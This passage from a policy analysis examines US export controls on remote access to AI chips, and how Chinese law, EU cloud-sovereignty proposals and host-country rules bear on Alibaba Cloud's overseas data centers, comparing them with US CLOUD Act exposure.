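The main argument for the rule is that a model trained on Nvidia chips in Johor is the same as one trained on them in Hangzhou, so a control that stops shipments but allows rentals does little to slow Chinese AI. BIS (2026) said the aim was to keep companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. Johnson (2026) writes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule refers specifically to training advanced models.

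The gap was probably large. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote access could make up about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, Chan reported. The forecast was made before the rule, but the reaction of Chinese companies suggests that it was not wildly off. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

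Lau also made the most common argument against it, that Chinese companies will now rely on Chinese chips and the domestic industry will develop faster. I find this argument hard to dismiss, because rented chips gave Washington something that a domestic supply does not.

The United States could cut off access to computing in Malaysia at any time, as it has just shown, but it has no such control over a T-Head chip made in China. However, China was already trying to replace American chips, and Wu himself says Alibaba's production will not ramp up until 2027 or 2028. The rule therefore probably gives the United States a year or two in which Chinese companies have less computing for training, but reduces its influence somewhat afterward.

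Other objections concern how the government made the rule. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this was unprecedented. The rule took effect without the usual prior round of public comment, and comments are being accepted until 19 January 2027. It also came days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over reports of a relationship with Megaspeed's former head (he was reinstated 11 days later). The scandal may have hastened the rule, but Wiley's lawyers call the rule "long-awaited", and BIS had been asking about the problem since 2023. The Chinese government calls the rule "economic coercion".

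Enforcement could also be difficult. Data center operators and exporters have to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership, and the contracts may pass through several companies in several countries. A Chinese company could also rent a few hundred chips at each of many unconnected sites, which would work poorly for training a large model but might be good enough for inference. Stan reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new license rules, so Malaysia and Brazil have their own reasons to monitor Chinese tenants.

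Alibaba warned on 19 November that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centers around the world, but did not say which, and said it was still assessing the consequences. All thirteen sites in the 2025 plan had opened by then, so the warning presumably concerns later projects. Of the eight places in the September 2026 plan, Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and Hong Kong (which US export rules treat as part of China) are subject to license requirements for controlled chips, whoever the buyer is. Alibaba Cloud can still open ordinary cloud sites in all three, so the rule is more likely to limit the AI services it can sell there than to stop it from building.

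## Local data storage and host countries' concerns about Chinese control

Alibaba Cloud's new regions let customers keep their data in or near their own country, but the company that runs the servers still has a Chinese parent. Local storage provides data residency, which means that data is stored and processed within a given country or bloc. It provides only part of data sovereignty, which is a country's ability to decide whose laws and orders govern its data, wherever the servers are.

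No government or regulator in the eight host places appears to have objected publicly to any of the thirteen new sites. But several of these places have rules that would keep a Chinese-owned cloud from handling sensitive data, and the EU may soon add more.

### A French company's records in Paris

Suppose a French retailer keeps its customer records in Paris with the local subsidiary of a Chinese cloud company. If the backups are in France too, the retailer has French data residency. This has legal value because French police can search the data center with a warrant, and the French privacy regulator can inspect it and fine the subsidiary under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

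Data stored in a host country can still be read from abroad, because cloud providers manage their servers remotely. An engineer in Hangzhou with the right permissions can open a file stored in Paris as easily as an engineer there can. In 2021 Line, Japan's most popular messaging app, admitted that engineers at a Chinese affiliate had been able to see personal data on its servers in Japan.

Encryption helps if the retailer holds the keys. Cloud providers usually create and store the keys by default, so they can decrypt the data. If the retailer encrypts the records before uploading them and keeps the only key, the provider has little of use to hand over. This works well for backups but badly for a live database or an AI model, because the servers have to decrypt the data to work on it. Some processors can protect data even while the servers are using it, but the retailer has to trust the chip's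 design and the provider's setup.

French courts and regulators can give orders to the subsidiary. The Chinese government has no authority in Paris, but it can order the parent company in China to obtain the records. The GDPR generally bars the subsidiary from handing over personal data solely because of a foreign order, so its managers could refuse. But if the parent's engineers have access to the servers, they can get the records without the subsidiary's help, and the retailer may never find out.

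### What Chinese law requires

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organizations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts in accordance with law" and to keep what they learn of those efforts secret. Under Article 35 of the 2021 Data Security Law, police and state security agencies that need data for an investigation or for national security must go through a strict approval procedure. Once they have done so, "relevant organizations and individuals shall cooperate", and neither this article nor Article 7 mentions a court.

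Lawyers disagree about whether these duties extend to data abroad. In 2018 the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun argued, in an opinion that Huawei submitted to US regulators, that the intelligence law does not bind a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries. The Chinese foreign ministry said in 2023 that the government would never ask companies to break local law by providing data held abroad. Donald Clarke, a scholar of Chinese law at George Washington University, argued in a 2019 reply to the Zhong Lun opinion that the wording of the statutes matters little because Chinese companies have no realistic way to refuse the state.

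Clarke's argument is more persuasive for the Paris example. The order would go to a company in Hangzhou, so Beijing would not need a law that applies in France.

In May 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could remotely access European users' data and TikTok had not shown that the data had protection there equivalent to the EU's. The commission treated remote access from China as a transfer to China, even when the servers were elsewhere. It did not find that the Chinese authorities had obtained any data. TikTok appealed. Alibaba Cloud would face the same test if its engineers in China could read personal data stored in Paris or Amsterdam.

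### What Alibaba promises

In June 2026, Alibaba Cloud said it had built its new infrastructure in France, Japan, Malaysia and Mexico "with strict data privacy and sovereignty in mind" and in line with local rules on cybersecurity and data governance. At the Amsterdam launch, it offered to support customers who need their data stored and processed in the Netherlands and within Europe. One of its Dutch partners, orq.ai, sells access to Qwen and promises "strict EU data localisation".

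There is no particular reason to doubt these promises about location, but the announcements do not explain which staff outside the host country can reach the servers, or how Alibaba would respond to a Chinese order for a foreign customer's data. A commitment to follow French law does not release the parent company from Chinese law. The ISO 27001 certificate that covers many of the sites means that an auditor found a sound system for managing security risks. This is useful against hackers and careless staff, but the auditor does not assess whether the owner could resist its own government.

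Alibaba Cloud also launched a new version of Apsara Stack at the Amsterdam event. Apsara Stack runs Alibaba's cloud software on the customer's own premises and is aimed at public bodies, banks and telecom companies. Running the software on premises protects data better than using a local region, because a customer who controls the building and the network can block Alibaba's access. The customer loses some of that protection if it lets Alibaba's support staff log in or installs updates it cannot inspect.

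### France, the Netherlands and the EU

France has the strictest rules of the eight hosts. Its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, certifies cloud services as suitable for sensitive data under a standard called SecNumCloud. Since 2022 the standard has required protection from non-European law as well as technical security. A single non-European shareholder may hold at most 24% of the provider, and all non-European shareholders together may hold at most 39%, so a wholly owned Alibaba subsidiary could not qualify. A 2024 law requires state bodies that put particularly sensitive data in a commercial cloud to choose a service that protects it from foreign governments. Alibaba Cloud can still sell to the retailers and game companies it names as its main customers.

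The EU may apply a similar idea to public bodies in all its member states. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which sets four "assurance levels" for cloud services. *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (Inside Global Tech, 2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, explains that nearly all cloud providers to the public sector would have to meet at least level 1. Level 1 requires providers to be established in the EU and to keep customer data there. Alibaba Cloud could probably meet both conditions from Paris, Amsterdam or its older region in Frankfurt.

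Another condition of level 1 would be much harder to meet. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) requires a foreign-controlled provider to guarantee that no "laws and practices" in its home country force it to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. A government that learns of such flaws early could use them for hacking. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their network products to the industry ministry within two days.

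Alibaba Cloud has been in trouble over such reporting before. In late 2021 one of its engineers found a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging tool, and told the software's developers. Chinese media reported that the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry as well. Log4j was not Alibaba's own product, so the two-day rule may not strictly have applied, but the draft act covers practices as well as laws.

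Alibaba's lawyers could argue that the reporting duty falls on the parent, not its European subsidiary. If that argument failed, the act would shut Alibaba Cloud out of most public-sector work in the EU even if all the data stayed in Paris. A public body can waive the draft's requirements on where servers and data are located, but the clause on reporting flaws has no such waiver.

Level 2 requires technical and legal measures that prevent a foreign government or parent company from reaching customer data, and level 3 generally excludes foreign-controlled providers. ICLE, a US research center that criticizes the proposal, cites a Commission estimate that about 10% of public-sector uses would need the top levels. The levels are not a condition for operating in the EU, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, so private customers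 could keep using Alibaba Cloud.

In January 2026 the Commission separately proposed a revision of the EU Cybersecurity Act that would let it designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks and restrict suppliers connected to them. The revision would affect 18 sectors, including energy and transport, according to Xinhua's *EU cybersecurity revision could cost the Netherlands up to 2.2 bln euros* (2026). The main concern is Huawei's network equipment, and the draft would give mobile operators at most 36 months to remove high-risk suppliers' components, as Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) explains.

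EU governments have reportedly dropped the power to name countries because they feared Chinese economic retaliation. Kitson (2026) reports in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* that the EU could still act against individual companies. The change helps Alibaba because its nationality alone would no longer trigger restrictions, but the EU could still list it as a high-risk supplier. Both proposals are still in the EU's legislative process, and neither restricts Alibaba Cloud today.

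The Netherlands is wary of both China and the Commission's methods. In 2023 the head of its domestic intelligence service called China the greatest threat to Dutch economic security. In June 2026 the Dutch justice minister, David van Weel, told parliament that the government was concerned about the proposed power to label whole countries and suppliers as high-risk, according to Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. He thought the criteria were unclear and the economic and geopolitical consequences could be far-reaching. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, by contrast, criticized the retreat from naming countries, though neither he nor van Weel was discussing Alibaba's data centers.

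In 2023, Belgium's state security service confirmed that it was looking for possible espionage around Alibaba's logistics hub at Liège airport. Alibaba denied any wrongdoing. Belgium is not one of the eight host countries, but this is the closest European precedent for an objection to an Alibaba site.

### South Korea and Brazil

In July 2024, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined AliExpress, Alibaba's international shopping site, about 1.98 billion won ($1.4 million). AliExpress had passed Korean customers' details to more than 180,000 sellers abroad without properly telling the customers or putting safeguards in its contracts. The commission did not accuse it of giving data to the Chinese government. The case is about e-commerce, but it shows the limits of storing data locally, because a server in Seoul would not have stopped AliExpress from sending addresses to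 sellers in China.

In September 2025, South Korea's competition authority approved a joint venture between Alibaba and the Korean retailer Shinsegae. It required AliExpress and Shinsegae's shopping site, Gmarket, to keep their Korean customer data separate in the market for overseas purchases for three years. This limit on access is closer to what a worried government would want from Alibaba Cloud than a promise of local storage, though it is harder to enforce. There is no sign that the authority has objected to Alibaba Cloud's data centers in the country.

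Brazil's rules are more favorable to Alibaba because they focus more on where the data is. The general data protection law, in force since 2020, applies to companies that process data in Brazil, whatever their nationality. It does not require private companies to keep data in the country, and it allows transfers abroad under conditions such as approved contract clauses. A 2021 instruction from the president's Institutional Security Office sets tighter limits for federal agencies, generally requiring them to keep restricted information in Brazil, along with a backup of other data they store abroad.

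A Brazilian region therefore makes Alibaba Cloud a more realistic supplier to the Brazilian government. The company offers the region to public institutions as well as businesses, according to w.media, and one of its local partners mentioned data residency as a selling point. To win federal contracts, Alibaba Cloud would still have to meet security requirements and follow procurement rules.

### Japan, Malaysia, Mexico and Dubai

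Japan has the most relevant rules of the other four. Under a 2022 economic security law, operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks must give the government their plans for important equipment and outsourced maintenance, and the government can consider foreign influence over the supplier. The law does not name China, and ordinary Japanese retailers and game studios do not need approval to use Alibaba Cloud. After the Line affair, Japan's privacy regulator told Line to supervise its contractors better, so the regulator cares about access to data from abroad as well as where the data is stored.

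Malaysia regulates transfers of personal data abroad but has no general ban on Chinese cloud providers. Mexico replaced its data protection law in 2025 and abolished its independent privacy regulator, so the lack of official objections there is weaker evidence that nobody is worried. Dubai requires cloud providers to obtain a local security certification before they serve government bodies. Its government seems to welcome Alibaba Cloud, since its media office publicized the company's second data center there. A Chinese provider may help these governments avoid relying entirely on American ones.

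### US allegations about China's military

The most serious accusations against Alibaba come from the United States, which is not one of the eight hosts. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo that accused the company of helping the Chinese military against American targets and giving the Chinese authorities customer data, including internet addresses and payment records. The memo reportedly drew on declassified intelligence, but the newspaper could not verify the claims, and Alibaba called them completely false.

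On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies. The list covers companies that contribute to China's defense industry as well as those the military controls (Tang, 2026, *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*), so being on it does not mean that the Pentagon found Alibaba Cloud had handed over customers' data.

The listing bars the Pentagon from signing new contracts with Alibaba from 30 June 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Alibaba sues Pentagon over blacklist decision*. From 2027 it will also restrict indirect purchases of the company's products. The listing could make companies that supply the Pentagon more cautious about using Alibaba Cloud, but it does not stop anyone in Brazil or France from using it.

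Alibaba sued in June, arguing that the decision had "no basis in fact or law". A spokesperson said the company was not "part of any military-civil fusion strategy", meaning China's policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the armed forces, according to Global Times' *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag* (2026). On 26 October a federal judge barred the government from denying Pentagon contracts to companies because they do business with Alibaba's lobbyists, but Alibaba remains on the list while its case continues, according to Baptista and Chen's *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* (2026).

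Other companies have had some success challenging the Pentagon's list in court. An appeals court found merit in the drone maker DJI's argument that unclassified records did not support its designation, and the biotech company WuXi AppTec won an injunction blocking its inclusion. These rulings are a reason not to treat the Pentagon's label as proof, but they don't clear Alibaba. Customers in Paris or São Paulo cannot check the allegation about customer data without access to the intelligence, and Alibaba cannot easily disprove it.

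### The comparison with American clouds

Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American cloud providers must also hand over data in their possession, custody or control in response to a valid legal demand, even if the data is stored abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft France executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that Microsoft would never give French data to US authorities without France's consent. He added that this had not happened. If the French retailer moved its records from Alibaba to Microsoft, a foreign parent would still control the servers.

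US and Chinese safeguards against government access to data differ considerably. Under the CLOUD Act, US investigators generally need a judge's warrant to obtain the content of customers' files, and Microsoft has fought such warrants in open court. American providers also publish how many demands they receive. These protections have gaps, since US law allows secrecy orders, and in 2008 Congress separately allowed intelligence agencies to target foreigners abroad without individual warrants. But Chinese companies have no comparable record of successfully resisting their state security agencies in court.

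EU policy reflects this difference. Since 2023 the EU has recognized US data protection as adequate for companies that join a special program, but it has made no such decision for China. The proposed cloud act would also treat the two unequally in practice, because the United States has no general law like the Chinese rule on reporting software flaws. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion, 2026) finds that even level 2 leaves room for "sovereign cloud" arrangements with the large American providers, and that about 70% of public-sector activity would stay at level 1. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) therefore goes too far in saying that no US provider can legally meet the draft standards.

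S3NS, a French company that Thales controls, already sells Google's cloud technology and obtained SecNumCloud certification in December 2025. Alibaba could in principle license its software to a European operator in the same way, but it has not announced plans to.

The comparison favors Alibaba only on scale. US companies dominate most of Europe's software and cloud markets, according to European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), so a hostile decision in Washington could disrupt far more European organizations than one in Beijing could through Alibaba Cloud. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* notes that a leading American AI model was abruptly suspended nine days after the Commission published its proposals. China's weaker legal protection probably matters more to a single customer choosing where to put confidential records, but dependence on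 American clouds is the larger problem for a government worried about its whole economy.
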